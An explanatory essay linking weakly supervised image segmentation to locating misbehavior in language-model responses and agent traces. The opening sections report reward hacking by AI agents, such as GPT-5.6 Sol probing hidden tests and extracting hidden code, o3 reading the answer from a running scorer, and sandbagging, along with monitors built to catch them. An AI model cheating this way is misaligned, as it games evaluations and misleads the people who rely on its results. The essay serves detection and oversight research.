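# What image segmentation teaches about locating model misbehavior from coarse labels

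## From a label on the whole to a map of the parts

Misbehavior localization is the task of finding which words of a language model's response, or which steps of an agent's run, are bad. Detectors for this task often learn from labels on whole responses and whole runs, because developers can get many of them. Image segmentation, the task of giving every pixel of an image a class, has an older version of the same problem. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have trained networks on labels for whole images ("contains a dog") and then used the networks to outline the dog. Researchers have closely studied the errors in these outlines, and their findings may help anyone who tries the same thing with text.

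In a June 2026 evaluation, METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI agents can do, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent setup. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this is about 11.3 hours if METR counts the runs with cheating as failures and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes.

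A yes or no per run is enough for that calculation, but a reviewer who wants to check the verdict or repair the task also needs to know where in the run the cheating happened. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The reviewer has to find the submission with the exploit, or the command that extracted the code, in the agent trace, which is the ordered record of the agent's messages, actions, tool calls and results. Traces can be long. The two collections of failed runs in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) average 29.3 and 119.7 steps.

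The bad part can also be very small. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a run in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast GPU program, whose output a scorer compared with a known answer. A few lines of o3's code searched the running scorer for the answer it had already computed and returned that answer. In this run, o3 described the trick in its code comments, but METR reports that in other runs a person must know the task well and read the code carefully to tell whether the agent cheated.

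### What the labels cost

A coarse label applies to a whole item, such as an image, a response or an agent run, without identifying which part led to it. A fine label applies to a part of the item, such as a pixel, a step, a token (a word or word fragment that a language model reads or writes) or a span of tokens.

For agent failures, the coarse label takes almost no human effort. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, point out that an automatic evaluator can often establish that a task failed, while finding the responsible step takes expert time. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, had three experts mark the responsible step in 184 failed runs. The experts spent 84.3 hours in total, about 27 minutes per run, and were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their labels. *Rethinking Failure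 Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports about 346 expert-hours for 289 runs, each read by three experts. Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *MAADBench*, put annotation for the TRAIL benchmark at 115 person-minutes and roughly $38 per trace, with four more people verifying the first annotator's work. Some of the experts' doubt may come from the question itself. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes other researchers' argument that asking for a single responsible step is often ill-posed.

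The gap between coarse and fine labeling time is smaller for images. Bearman, Russakovsky and colleagues (2015), in *What's the Point*, estimated that labeling an image for the presence or absence of 20 classes takes 20.0 seconds, and that outlining every object as well brings the total to 239.7 seconds, about twelve times as long. Software has since made outlining faster. *SAM 3* (2025) reports that AI checkers doubled the throughput of mask annotation in a domain new to them. Software also speeds up the annotation of agent traces. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 coding runs with more than 63,000 steps, too many to annotate by hand alone, so Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, though two people still had to check them against the complete trace.

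Cheating takes more work to label than failure, even coarsely, because a successful cheat earns a passing score. METR (2025) published MALT, a dataset of 10,919 agent runs, each labeled as a whole. People reviewed 2,690 of them. METR presumes the rest are benign, with an estimated error rate of 6 percent.

### Maps and the detectors that draw them

A map is the set of scores a detector gives to the parts of one item, before or after a threshold turns the scores into marks. A good map saves a reviewer time, since they can read five steps and skip a hundred.

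A filter that stops a response midway can use only what the model has written so far. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for coding agents that updates its score while the agent is still writing. They trained it on labels for whole runs, so its score on a half-written turn is a forecast of the label that the finished run will get. A high forecast is a good reason to stop a response, but it is weaker evidence about which lines are bad, since it can come before the shortcut appears.

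Developers who penalize misbehavior in training want the penalty to fall on the step where it occurred. Jiang and colleagues used their monitor's score as a penalty in reinforcement learning, with prompts that invited shortcuts, and the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91 percent to 1–5 percent. Those runs had at most three turns. In a run of a hundred steps, a penalty on the whole run also falls on every step without misbehavior. Ma and colleagues cite work on mathematical reasoning in which labels on steps gave a substantially better training signal than labels on outcomes.

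Most detectors in this field are probes, guard models or prompted judges. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes at each token. It can score every token with very little extra compute, and the monitor of Jiang and colleagues relies on probes. A guard model is a separate model trained to classify text or traces. It usually outputs one score for the whole text or trace, so another method has to spread that score over the parts. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to look for misbehavior, and it can output a step number if asked.

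All three can be good at judging whole runs. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad run scores above a randomly chosen good one. On MALT, METR's best prompted judges reached 0.96 for reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting the scoring or the task setup) and 0.91 for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small detector that scored 0.947, compared with 0.951 for a prompted judge given the same information. The detector cost about a ten-thousandth as much per run. Jiang and colleagues combined probes with simple features of the finished code and reached 0.997 when comparing runs on the same problem.

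These results measure detection, and a detector can achieve all of them while marking the wrong place. Fewer results measure localization. In 2025, METR prompted Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the indices of the steps where an agent had cheated. METR reports a very high false-positive rate for the runs this method flagged, but it doesn't report how accurate the indices were.

### Bags and instances

Machine learning has a standard description of training on coarse labels. In multiple-instance learning the item that carries the label is a bag and the parts inside it are instances. Write $y_i = 1$ if instance $i$ is bad and $0$ if not. The standard assumption is that the bag's label is

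$$Y = \max(y_1, \dots, y_n),$$

so that a positive bag holds at least one positive instance and a negative bag holds none. Bearman and colleagues trained a segmentation network on this principle. Their loss falls when each class present in an image gets a high probability on at least one pixel, and when no pixel gets a high probability for an absent class.

*Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (Niu, Haddadi and Pang, 2025) applies the scheme to text. The response is the bag, its tokens are the instances, and GPT-4.1 supplies the coarse label by judging whether the answer is correct. During training, the detector scores every token, and the loss widens the gap between the highest token scores in wrong answers and the highest in right ones. (Averaging roughly the top tenth of the scores is one pooling rule, a way to combine the scores of the parts into one score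 for the whole.) The paper reports AUROC for whole responses and shows one illustrative example of token scores.

A negative bag gives much more information about its instances than a positive bag does, because every instance in it must be negative. A positive bag of $n$ instances rules out only the case where all of them are negative, which leaves $2^n - 1$ possible labelings. For a wrong answer of 10 tokens, a typical length in one of Niu and colleagues' experiments, the coarse label is consistent with 1,023 possible sets of wrong tokens. Choosing among them depends on other bags and on the design of the detector.

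The assumption that negative bags contain no positive instances can also be false. Ma and colleagues built multi-agent escape-room tasks in which every step has a known right answer. Depending on the model, 7.7 to 30.4 percent of failed actions occurred in puzzles that the agents went on to solve. If the coarse label is whether the agents solved the puzzle, these solved puzzles are negative bags that contain positive instances, and training on them teaches the detector not to flag some errors.

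### Three ways for a map to be wrong

Suppose a response contains a bad span of 10 tokens, and a map marks some tokens as bad. Precision is the share of marked tokens that are bad. Recall is the share of bad tokens that are marked. Intersection over union, or overlap, is the number of tokens that are both marked and bad divided by the number that are marked, bad, or both. Bearman and colleagues, like most segmentation researchers, report its average over classes.

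| Map | Precision | Recall | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens, both bad | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 40 tokens, including all 10 bad ones | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 10 tokens just after the bad span | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The map with 2 tokens under-localizes, marking only some of the bad text. The map with 40 tokens over-localizes, marking harmless text along with the bad. Their overlap scores are close even though their errors are opposite, because overlap equals $1/(1/P + 1/R - 1)$, where $P$ is precision, $R$ is recall and neither is zero, and this value stays the same when $P$ and $R$ are swapped. The difference still matters in practice. A reviewer can start from the 2 correct tokens and read outward, but a filter that deletes only those 2 leaves most of the bad span in place. A filter that uses the 40-token map removes the whole bad span, along with 30 harmless tokens.

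The map in the last row is misplaced. It marks something that accompanies or follows the misbehavior, perhaps the error message after a bad command, instead of the misbehavior itself. The overlap score for such a map is zero whether it lies one token or a thousand from the span. For agent steps, Zhang and colleagues therefore add a measure that counts a guess as correct if it is within a set number of steps of the right one.

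A detector can make any of these errors and still classify whole responses perfectly. If it gives a high score to one bad token in every bad response and to no token in any good response, its response-level AUROC is 1, but its recall on the 10-token span is 0.1.

### From pixels to tokens and steps

There is reason to expect maps over text and agent traces to make the same errors as segmentation maps, because the training signal is similar. In both settings the loss depends on the verdict for the whole, so once that verdict is right, marking the rest of the bad part barely lowers the loss. One telltale patch of an image or phrase in a response can be enough to get the verdict right. Features that reliably occur alongside the bad part also help, even if they lie outside it. The class activation map, the classic map in vision, records how much each image position adds to the classifier's score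 for a class, so it reflects whatever evidence the classifier used.

Video offers some support, since a video, like a trace, has an order in time. *A Survey on Video Anomaly Detection via Deep Learning* (Alinezhad Noghre, Danesh Pazho and Tabkhi, 2025) describes detectors that treat a video as a bag of instances and count it as anomalous if at least one instance is. According to the survey, the main limitation of this approach is that it often overlooks subtle or less prominent anomalies, which is under-localization in a sequence, or something close to it.

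Text differs from both in how its parts relate. A language model computes its activations at each token from all the tokens before it, so the state at the end of a sentence can carry information about a mistake at the beginning. An image network also mixes information from neighboring pixels, but it has no such one-way flow toward the end. A version of Niu and colleagues' detector that read only the last token came within 0.03 AUROC of the version that chose its tokens, on both datasets and both models they tried. This suggests that a probe can judge a response well from a token where nothing is wrong, though the answers averaged only 10 to 18 tokens and the gap may widen for longer ones.

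In an agent trace, earlier steps can cause later ones, whereas a boat doesn't produce the water that a segmentation network may confuse it with. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues show a failed run in which a wrong click at step 12 took the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agent spent later steps on recovery attempts that also went off course. Each of those later steps looks bad, often worse than the click. The researchers call this downstream contamination, and it should make maps more likely to misplace the error by marking it too late.

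Some misbehavior consists of not doing something. One agent in MALT said that it could not reach the required accuracy and stopped, with about half of its token budget unspent, on a task that other models and people had completed. METR cautions that giving up early is not necessarily sandbagging. If it is, the fault lies in the work the agent left undone, and it is hard to say which tokens a correct map would mark, whereas an image of a dog always has dog pixels to mark. METR also found that its judges needed the model's written reasoning to catch sandbagging, and suspects that much of it never shows in the output.

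Even an overt cheat may be impossible to recognize from the trace. *BenchShield* (2026) had a prompted model read 40 runs, each with its task description and outcome, and judge whether the agent had hacked the reward. The model was right 36.4 percent of the time, worse than a coin flip. The sample is small, and METR's judges did far better on MALT. But the people who decided the correct labels also consulted the grader's source code and the environment's configuration, and a map of the trace cannot mark either of those.

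## How an image-level label becomes a pixel mask

Segmentation researchers usually go from image labels to pixel masks in five steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict the image labels.
2. Compute a class activation map for each class in the image.
3. Mark the positions above a threshold. These are the seeds.
4. Spread the seeds to similar or adjacent pixels.
5. Train a segmentation network on the resulting masks as if they were true. Masks used this way are pseudo-labels: fine labels that came from a model.

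The field's two dominant benchmarks are PASCAL VOC 2012, which has 20 object classes, and MS COCO, which has 80. Both also include background as a class. Scores on both are the mean overlap across classes, in percent.

### Reading a map off a classifier

A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of feature maps. Each map $f_k$ holds one number per position on a coarse grid, and the number is high where the network detects some visual pattern. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, worked with networks that average each feature map over its $N$ positions and then compute a class score as a weighted sum of the averages:

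$$F_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y), \qquad S = \sum_k w_k F_k.$$

Both operations are linear, so the two sums can trade places:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y} M(x,y), \qquad M(x,y) = \sum_k w_k f_k(x,y).$$

$M$ is the class activation map, and the class score is its average over positions. (Zhou and colleagues write a sum where this has an average. The constant factor doesn't change which positions score highest.)

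For example, a dog classifier might have two feature maps over a grid of four cells. One responds to fur and has weight 2, and the other responds to water and has weight −1.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur, $f_1$ | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Water, $f_2$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Map, $M = 2f_1 - f_2$ | 8 | 2 | 1 | −3 |

The class score is $(8 + 2 + 1 - 3)/4 = 2$. A threshold at half the maximum marks only cell 1, and a threshold at zero marks cells 1, 2 and 3. Zhou and colleagues use 20 percent of the maximum, here 1.6, which marks cells 1 and 2. Training the classifier doesn't determine which of these masks is right, because the loss depends on the map only through its average, so a map with a 2 in every cell would have the same loss.

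So the threshold has to come from somewhere else. *Region-CAM* (Cai and Abhayaratne, 2025) notes that researchers customarily report the threshold that gives the best result, and finding it takes at least a few true masks. On the VOC training images, ordinary class activation maps reach a mean overlap of 46.5 at the best threshold but average only 26.8 over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Marking bad tokens with a detector trained on coarse labels will probably require some fine labels too, if only to set the cutoff.

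A coarse grid also makes the map less precise. When Zhou and colleagues removed the last layers of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, its final grid grew from 7 × 7 to 14 × 14 positions and its localization error fell from 49.3 to 43.0 percent, even though the original network was better at classification. (A localization counts as correct if one of the network's five best guesses has the right class and a good enough box around the object.) Each position also summarizes a wide area of the image, so a high value shows roughly where the evidence is but doesn't trace its edge.

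With some hand-tuned rules for choosing boxes, the error on the test set was 37.1 percent. Zhou and colleagues compare this with 34.2 percent for AlexNet trained with full supervision, but the gap is small mostly because AlexNet is an older network. With full supervision, GoogLeNet itself had an error of 26.7 percent.

### Gradient saliency

The derivation above needs a network that ends in average pooling and a linear layer, but gradient saliency works on any differentiable classifier, including transformers. It scores each input pixel by the absolute value of the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel.

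Saliency maps are noisy, and in tests by Zhou and colleagues they produced worse boxes than class activation maps, with an error of 50.6 percent on GoogLeNet. But they cover parts of the object that class activation maps miss. *Beyond Discriminative Regions* (Maruf, Daw and colleagues, 2023) divided each object's pixels into strong ones, where the class activation map is at least a quarter of its maximum, and weak ones, where it is lower. It then measured how many of each kind the two methods mark on VOC, using the threshold that gives each method its best mean overlap.

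| Source of seeds | Mean overlap | Recall, strong pixels | Recall, weak pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class activation map | 43.7 | 93.8 | 43.7 |
| Gradient saliency | 37.7 | 75.4 | 55.6 |
| Gradient saliency, smoothed over superpixels | 49.0 | 80.9 | 61.8 |

A superpixel is a small patch of similar pixels, and smoothing gives the whole patch one label. Also averaging the saliency over random crops of the image raised the mean overlap to 50.4.

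The coverage is wider because a pixel can affect the class score even where the map's value is low. Its influence passes through every layer and reaches a neighborhood of positions on the final grid, so its gradient can be large if any of those positions is active. Maruf and colleagues tested this with small networks trained on handwritten digits. When each layer processed only one pixel at a time, the two kinds of map performed about equally. As the layers covered wider neighborhoods, saliency recovered more of the weak pixels.

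Still, the comparison somewhat favors saliency. The weak pixels are defined as those where class activation maps score low, as Maruf and colleagues acknowledge, and the class activation map in the table got no superpixel smoothing, which might have helped it too. On COCO, the class activation map still had the higher mean overlap, 28.8 against 26.6 for the best version of saliency. Saliency looks like a reasonable choice when the classifier's design rules out class activation maps, or when missing part of an object is worse than marking some background, as long as the result is smoothed.

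### Spreading the seeds

Seeds from either source miss much of the object, for reasons the next section explains. The usual remedy is to spread scores from high-scoring pixels to similar ones. An early and influential version is AffinityNet, which trains a second network on the high-scoring pixels to predict how likely two pixels are to belong to the same class. A random walk then spreads scores across the image, moving more between pixels that the network rates as likely to share a class. *Learning structure-aware semantic segmentation with image-level supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used AffinityNet to turn maps with a mean overlap of 55.4 on the VOC training images into masks with 63.6.

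In *Cross-Image Region Mining with Region Prototypical Network for Weakly Supervised Segmentation*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2021) spread scores between images instead. If the map for one photo covers a bird's head and body, and the map for another covers only the head, the body features from the first photo can help find the body in the second.

Region-CAM, a two-part method by Cai and Abhayaratne, needs no second network and no further training. It starts from a classifier with five blocks of layers. Early blocks have fine grids and respond to edges and texture, while late blocks have coarse grids and respond to whole objects.

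The first part builds a better map from gradients at blocks 2 to 5. At each block, it takes the gradient of the class score with respect to every feature map, sets the negative values to zero, and adds up the rest at each position. It then scales the first three of the resulting maps and adds all four together. The late blocks give the object's rough location, and the earlier ones add detail.

The second part of the method spreads the scores among similar positions. At each of blocks 1 to 4, it sorts the positions into ten clusters by the similarity of their features. It then replaces each score with the average for its cluster, on the assumption that positions in the same cluster show the same kind of thing and should have the same score. It starts with the clusters from block 4, which separate object from background, and ends with those from block 1, which follow the object's edges.

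If cells 1 and 2 from the earlier four-cell example are in one cluster and cells 3 and 4 are in the other, averaging within each cluster changes the values from 8, 2, 1 and −3 to 5, 5, −1 and −1. (Region-CAM would have no negative values, but the arithmetic is the same.) The overall average is still 2, so the class score doesn't change. A threshold at half the maximum now marks cells 1 and 2 instead of only cell 1. If the dog fills those two cells, the mask now covers the whole dog instead of half of it. But if the clustering had grouped cell 1 with cell 3, both would have become 4.5, and the mask would have included a cell outside the dog.

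Cai and Abhayaratne measured each part separately.

| Mean overlap | Class activation map | Summed gradients | After spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, training images | 46.5 | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| VOC, validation images | 45.3 | 52.8 | 58.4 |
| COCO, validation images | 20.2 | 32.4 | 36.4 |

On VOC the two parts contribute about equally, and on COCO the first contributes most of the gain. The order of the blocks seems to matter less than having several. Clusters from block 1 alone add almost nothing (54.1), while those from block 3 alone raise the score to 56.7 and those from all four blocks raise it to 60.1. Using five clusters mixes object with background and using 25 breaks the object into pieces, but either choice lowers the score by only about two points. Region-CAM is also less sensitive to the threshold, averaging 38.4 over all thresholds.

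After this process, the map is a guess about the object's extent that combines the classifier's evidence with an assumption about similarity. The quality of the seed limits how accurate that guess can be. In the experiments of Liu, Zhang and colleagues, the seeds for dining tables lay mostly on the tableware, and smoothing the scores could not extend them to the table. Spreading can repair under-localization, but it does little for misplacement and may make it worse.

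### Training on the masks

Making a mask this way requires an image label, which a new image doesn't have. If a training image is labeled "dog" and "boat", the procedure can remove the "cat" mark from any pixel. *ModuSeg* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps by taking masks from CorrCLIP, a pretrained segmenter that accepts class names as text, and ruling out classes missing from the image label. Mean overlap rose from 68.7 to 78.8 on the VOC training images and from 42.5 to 54.6 on COCO. The same method applies to text. A developer can delete a detector's marks on responses labeled good and train on the remaining marks, as long as those responses contain no bad spans.

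The segmentation network learns to work without the image label, and its final accuracy is about the same as that of the initial masks. For ExCEL, a 2025 method, He and colleagues list a mean overlap of 78.0 for the initial masks on training images and 78.4 for the final network on validation images. For CLIP-ES, a 2023 method, the figures are 70.8 and 73.8.

The network can also learn the errors in the masks. Li and Boykov (2026), in *CRF Loss is How Networks Should Learn Boundaries in Weakly Supervised Segmentation*, blame the habit of turning uncertain scores into hard labels. Suppose the map gives a pixel a probability of 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog, and the pixel shows a dog. A hard label says "cat", and under the usual cross-entropy loss a network that is certain of the right answer gets an infinite penalty. Keeping the probabilities as a soft label isn't enough, because the network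 then minimizes its loss by copying the 0.6 and 0.4. Li and Boykov instead use the loss

$$-\ln \sum_c y_c\,\sigma_c,$$

where $y_c$ is the pseudo-label's probability for class $c$ and $\sigma_c$ is the network's. A certain answer of "dog" now costs $-\ln 0.4 \approx 0.92$, and a certain answer of "cat" costs $-\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51$. The push is still in the wrong direction, but it is weak enough for evidence from other pixels to overcome. For a pixel with equal probabilities there is no push at all.

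In Li and Boykov's tests on VOC, hard labels with the usual loss gave a mean overlap of 40.2, soft labels with the usual loss gave 43.3, and soft labels with the new loss gave 74.6. Rescaling the soft labels so that each class in the image has at least one confident pixel raised this to 77.8. These results probably overstate the harm of hard labels in general, because Li and Boykov applied no cleanup to the masks in this comparison and kept the other settings fixed. Several methods in their results table score above 75 with hard labels that were refined first.

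### Current scores, and where they come from

The maps from a decade ago score below 50 on VOC before any spreading. Recent systems score above 80, but most use models pretrained on other data. Many build on CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text. SAM, the Segment Anything Model, was trained on more than a billion masks on 11 million images. Cai and Abhayaratne object that a method that uses SAM no longer relies on image labels alone, and the scores support their objection.

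| System | Uses the benchmark's image labels | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCRE (2025) | yes | 75.5 | 47.2 |
| CorrCLIP, used directly | no | 74.8 | 45.0 |
| Li and Boykov | yes | 81.1 | 56.5 |
| He and colleagues | yes | 86.3 | 56.7 |
| SAM 3, used directly | no | 83.5 | 63.5* |
| Zhu and colleagues | yes | 89.5 | 67.6* |

*On the 2017 version of COCO. The other COCO scores are on the 2014 version, so the two groups are not strictly comparable.*

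PCRE has the best VOC score among the methods that Li and Boykov list as using image labels but not CLIP or SAM. CorrCLIP comes within a point of that score without training on any VOC labels.

He and colleagues segment images without training a model. They use the filtered CorrCLIP masks to cut objects out of the training images, and store a feature vector for each object in a bank. For a new image, a pretrained model called EntitySeg proposes unlabeled regions, and each region takes the most common class among the 25 most similar entries in the bank. The system uses image labels only to filter the CorrCLIP masks, and every outline comes from a pretrained model.

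*TAG* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has the highest scores in the table. It leaves SAM 3, the newest model in the SAM family, unchanged and trains small added modules to predict which classes an image contains. SAM 3 outlines whatever a short phrase names, and it already scores 83.5 on VOC with only the class names as prompts. The image labels add 6 points on VOC and about 4 on COCO.

Image labels add much more on unfamiliar images. On iSAID, a set of aerial photographs, SAM 3 alone scores 27.6 and the version trained on image labels scores 61.4. Even there, the labels don't have to come from people. When Zhu and colleagues trained on a multimodal language model's guesses about which classes were present, the score was 57.4.

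In this system, the labels mainly supply the names of things. Zhu et al. found that SAM 3 often draws an accurate outline around a cushion but calls it a pillow. On ADE20K, a set of varied scenes with 150 classes, keeping SAM 3's masks and correcting only their classes raised mean overlap by 47.2 points. Giving it perfect outlines and leaving the naming to SAM 3 made the result worse. He et al. found the opposite for their system on VOC, where perfect regions raised the score from 86.3 to 95.7, while a bank built from true masks raised it only to 86.7. This may be partly because VOC's 20 classes are easier to tell apart. It is also partly because EntitySeg cuts backgrounds into many pieces that don't match the annotators' regions.

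Agent traces are probably closer to the first case, since they come divided into steps, so a detector needs little help with outlines. The hard part is recognizing which step is bad. A pretrained language model may be able to do some of that without coarse labels, just as SAM 3 finds most dogs in VOC without VOC's labels. A developer would have to score the same pretrained model without coarse labels to find out what they contributed to a detector's localization.

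These systems come closer to fully supervised performance on some benchmarks than on others. Zhu and colleagues report the following scores for their system and the best fully supervised one they list.

| Mean overlap | Image labels, with SAM 3 | Best fully supervised |
|---|---|---|
| ADE20K | 52.7 | 61.2 |
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 80.3 | 85.4 |
| iSAID (aerial photographs) | 61.4 | 69.7 |

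The remaining gap is 5 to 8.5 points, and on all three datasets the image-label system outscores at least one fully supervised network. The closest reference for VOC and COCO is the bank that He and colleagues built from true masks, which scores 86.7 and 62.5 respectively. Those scores show what their system would gain from better masks, but they aren't an upper limit for full supervision, because no network was trained on the true masks.

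Near the top of the scale, errors in the reference masks also start to matter. In *Weakly Supervised Segmentation as Semantic-Based Regularization*, Colamonaco, Florea and Maene (2026) fine-tuned SAM with boxes and scribbles, which give more information about location than image labels do. They report results that can exceed fully supervised training, and they suspect this is partly because the human masks are imperfect. They show VOC images in which their pseudo-labels follow thin structures that the annotators left out.

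## Why the masks come out too small or too large

A class activation map usually misses part of the object and also covers some of the background. In the VOC comparison by Maruf and colleagues, the maps missed more than half of the objects' weak, low-scoring pixels, yet 44 percent of the pixels they marked lay outside the objects.

Both errors occur because the evidence for "train" doesn't cover the same pixels as the train. Much of the train is weak evidence, and some of the best evidence is on the ground beneath it.

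### Enough evidence to name the class

In a photo of a sheep, the map typically gives the head a high score and the body a low one. The loss explains part of this. For an image that contains the class, a common loss is

$$-\ln \sigma(S), \qquad \sigma(S) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-S}},$$

where $S$ is the class score, which is the average of the map. A score of 0 costs 0.69 and a score of 5 costs 0.007. If the head alone brings the score to 5, using the body to raise it to 6 saves only another 0.004. As Sun, Zhang and Barnes (2021), in *Inferring the Class Conditional Response Map for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, point out, the loss requires only a high enough average, however little of the object contributes to it.

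The sheep's head gets the high score because of the other images in the training set. A feature that responds to sheep's faces rarely responds when there is no sheep, so a large weight on it lowers the loss on sheep photos and barely raises it on other images. A feature that responds to pale, woolly texture also responds to some dogs and rugs. Since a large weight on it would raise the loss on those images, training gives it a smaller one.

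Maruf and colleagues describe another explanation, the information bottleneck. Each layer of a network discards some information about the image, and the last layer keeps only what classification needs. If most of the information about the sheep's body has been discarded by then, lowering the threshold on the final map won't recover it.

### Weak scores and high thresholds

Sun and colleagues argue that the classifier has learned something about the body. They marked every position with an activation above zero in the VOC training images, and this recovered 84 percent of the object pixels. By this measure, the map does include the weak regions, but they are much fainter than the strong ones.

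Recall alone is weak evidence, since a map that marks the whole image has a recall of 100 percent. Sun and colleagues themselves call the activation over-complete as well as uneven. Still, the result suggests that part of the bias comes from the threshold, which developers usually set as a share of the map's maximum. Suppose the head scores 10, the body 2 and the grass 1. A threshold at a quarter of the maximum would be 2.5, so the map would mark only the head. If the head scored 6 instead, the threshold would be 1.5 and the map would mark the body too, though the body's score hasn't changed.

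An experiment by Sun and colleagues gives better evidence because it changes the image without changing the trained classifier. They find the center of mass of the first map and cut the image into four pieces at that point. One piece contains the sheep's head, so in the others the classifier can use only the body. Within each piece, they paint over the highest-scoring pixels with the image's mean color, run the classifier again and add the new map to the old one. They stop when the newly activated area is less than 1 percent of the image.

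Splitting alone raised the mean overlap of the maps on the VOC training images from 48.0 to 49.9, painting over alone raised it to 50.2, and the two together raised it to 52.2. The network's weights never changed, so it must already have held some usable information about the weak regions. Sun and colleagues suspect that strong regions suppress weak ones inside the network, through negative weights and normalization, but they note that this would be hard to trace in a deep network. A mean overlap of 52.2 is still low, so either the final layer has lost some of the object or these methods don't recover everything the layer holds.

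### Rails under trains, water under boats

Lowering the threshold brings in the sheep's body, but also any background that often appears with the object. Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016), in *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation*, looked for such distractors in the 1,000 classes of labeled photos in ImageNet. For each class, they took the regions a classifier had marked, grouped those with similar features, and had a person judge whether each group showed the object. In 182 classes, at least one group showed something else, such as the snow around a snowmobile.

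*Railroad is not a Train* (Lee, Lee et al., 2021) measures how much of this background ends up in the masks. For boats and water, for example, its confusion ratio is the number of water pixels that a method labels "boat" divided by the number of boat pixels it labels correctly.

| Confusion ratio | Boat and water | Train and railroad | Train and platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class activation map | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
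| SEAM | 1.13 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Lee and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

SEAM trains the classifier to cover the full extent of each object, but it labels more than one pixel of water as boat for every boat pixel it gets right. Its masks are better than the plain maps on average, with a mean overlap across all classes of 55.4 against 48.0 on the training images. But in the comparison with railroads, its overlap for trains is lower, at 48.6 against 52.9. The plain maps label less background as object, partly because they cover so little. A developer who looked only at the average would miss that SEAM had made this error worse.

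Lee and colleagues reduced the confusion by adding information from outside the image labels. They used a salient-object detector, which outlines whatever stands out in a photo without naming it, and trained the classifier so that its combined maps would match this outline. The outline usually includes the train and leaves out the rails, so the classifier learns to treat the rails as background. Their main detector had learned from pixel-level masks of other images, but the method also worked with a detector that had learned without human masks. The final segmentation network then scored 68.8 on the VOC validation images, compared with 71.0 with the main detector.

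### When no threshold works

*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) showed that under some conditions even a perfect classifier would not solve this problem. The paper treats an image as a bag of patches, each showing one cue $M$, such as a duck's head, a duck's feet or water. It assumes that the classifier scores each patch with the exact probability $p(Y=1 \mid M)$ that an image with this cue has the label "duck".

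Under these assumptions, some threshold gives a perfect mask if and only if

$$\frac{p(Y=1 \mid M^{\text{fg}})}{p(Y=1 \mid M^{\text{bg}})} \ge 1$$

for every pair of an object cue $M^{\text{fg}}$ and a background cue $M^{\text{bg}}$. In other words, the least telling part of the object has to score at least as high as the most telling part of the background. When that condition fails, the problem is ill-posed: the image labels don't determine the right mask.

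Here is an example with trains.

| Patch | Part of the train | Probability of the label "train" |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the locomotive | yes | 0.98 |
| Rail | no | 0.90 |
| Roof | yes | 0.60 |
| Sky | no | 0.20 |

A threshold of 0.95 marks only the front, which is too little. Lowering it to 0.8 adds the rail, and lowering it to 0.5 adds the roof. Every threshold low enough to include the roof also includes the rail, so the mask goes from too small to too large and no threshold gives the correct one.

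More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the probabilities are already exact. Different data could. Suppose the training set has 1,000 rail patches, 900 of them in images labeled "train", and 1,000 patches that look like the roof, 600 of them in images labeled "train" and 400 in photos of warehouses. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, a longer version of the same work, describe two ways to change the balance:

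- Add negative images that contain the background cue. With more than 500 extra rail patches from photos of empty track, the rail's probability drops below $900/1{,}500 = 0.6$, and a threshold can separate it from the roof.
- Add positive images that show more of the neglected part. The roof's probability passes 0.9 only after more than 3,000 extra roof patches, since $3{,}600/4{,}000 = 0.9$, and the new images must not add rails.

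In this example, adding images of empty tracks is the easier fix. The equivalent for an agent monitor would be adding honest runs that contain the same surrounding steps as the cheating runs.

Choe and colleagues illustrate the problem with a duck's feet, which take up far fewer pixels in duck photos than water does. But rarity alone can't cause it. If duck feet appeared only in duck photos, a patch of feet would imply "duck" with probability 1, however rare such patches were. The feet also have to look like something in the negative images, perhaps the feet of geese. (Rare parts can still cause trouble in practice, because a real network has few examples to learn them from.)

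The proof also covers only maps whose scores are these probabilities. A method can avoid the proof's limits by using information that the image labels lack, as Lee and colleagues did with their outlines. According to Choe and colleagues, many earlier methods used such information without counting it as supervision. One team set its threshold after looking at a few example maps, and others chose the settings that scored best on the test set, which has location labels. Choe and colleagues conclude that some location labels are unavoidable.

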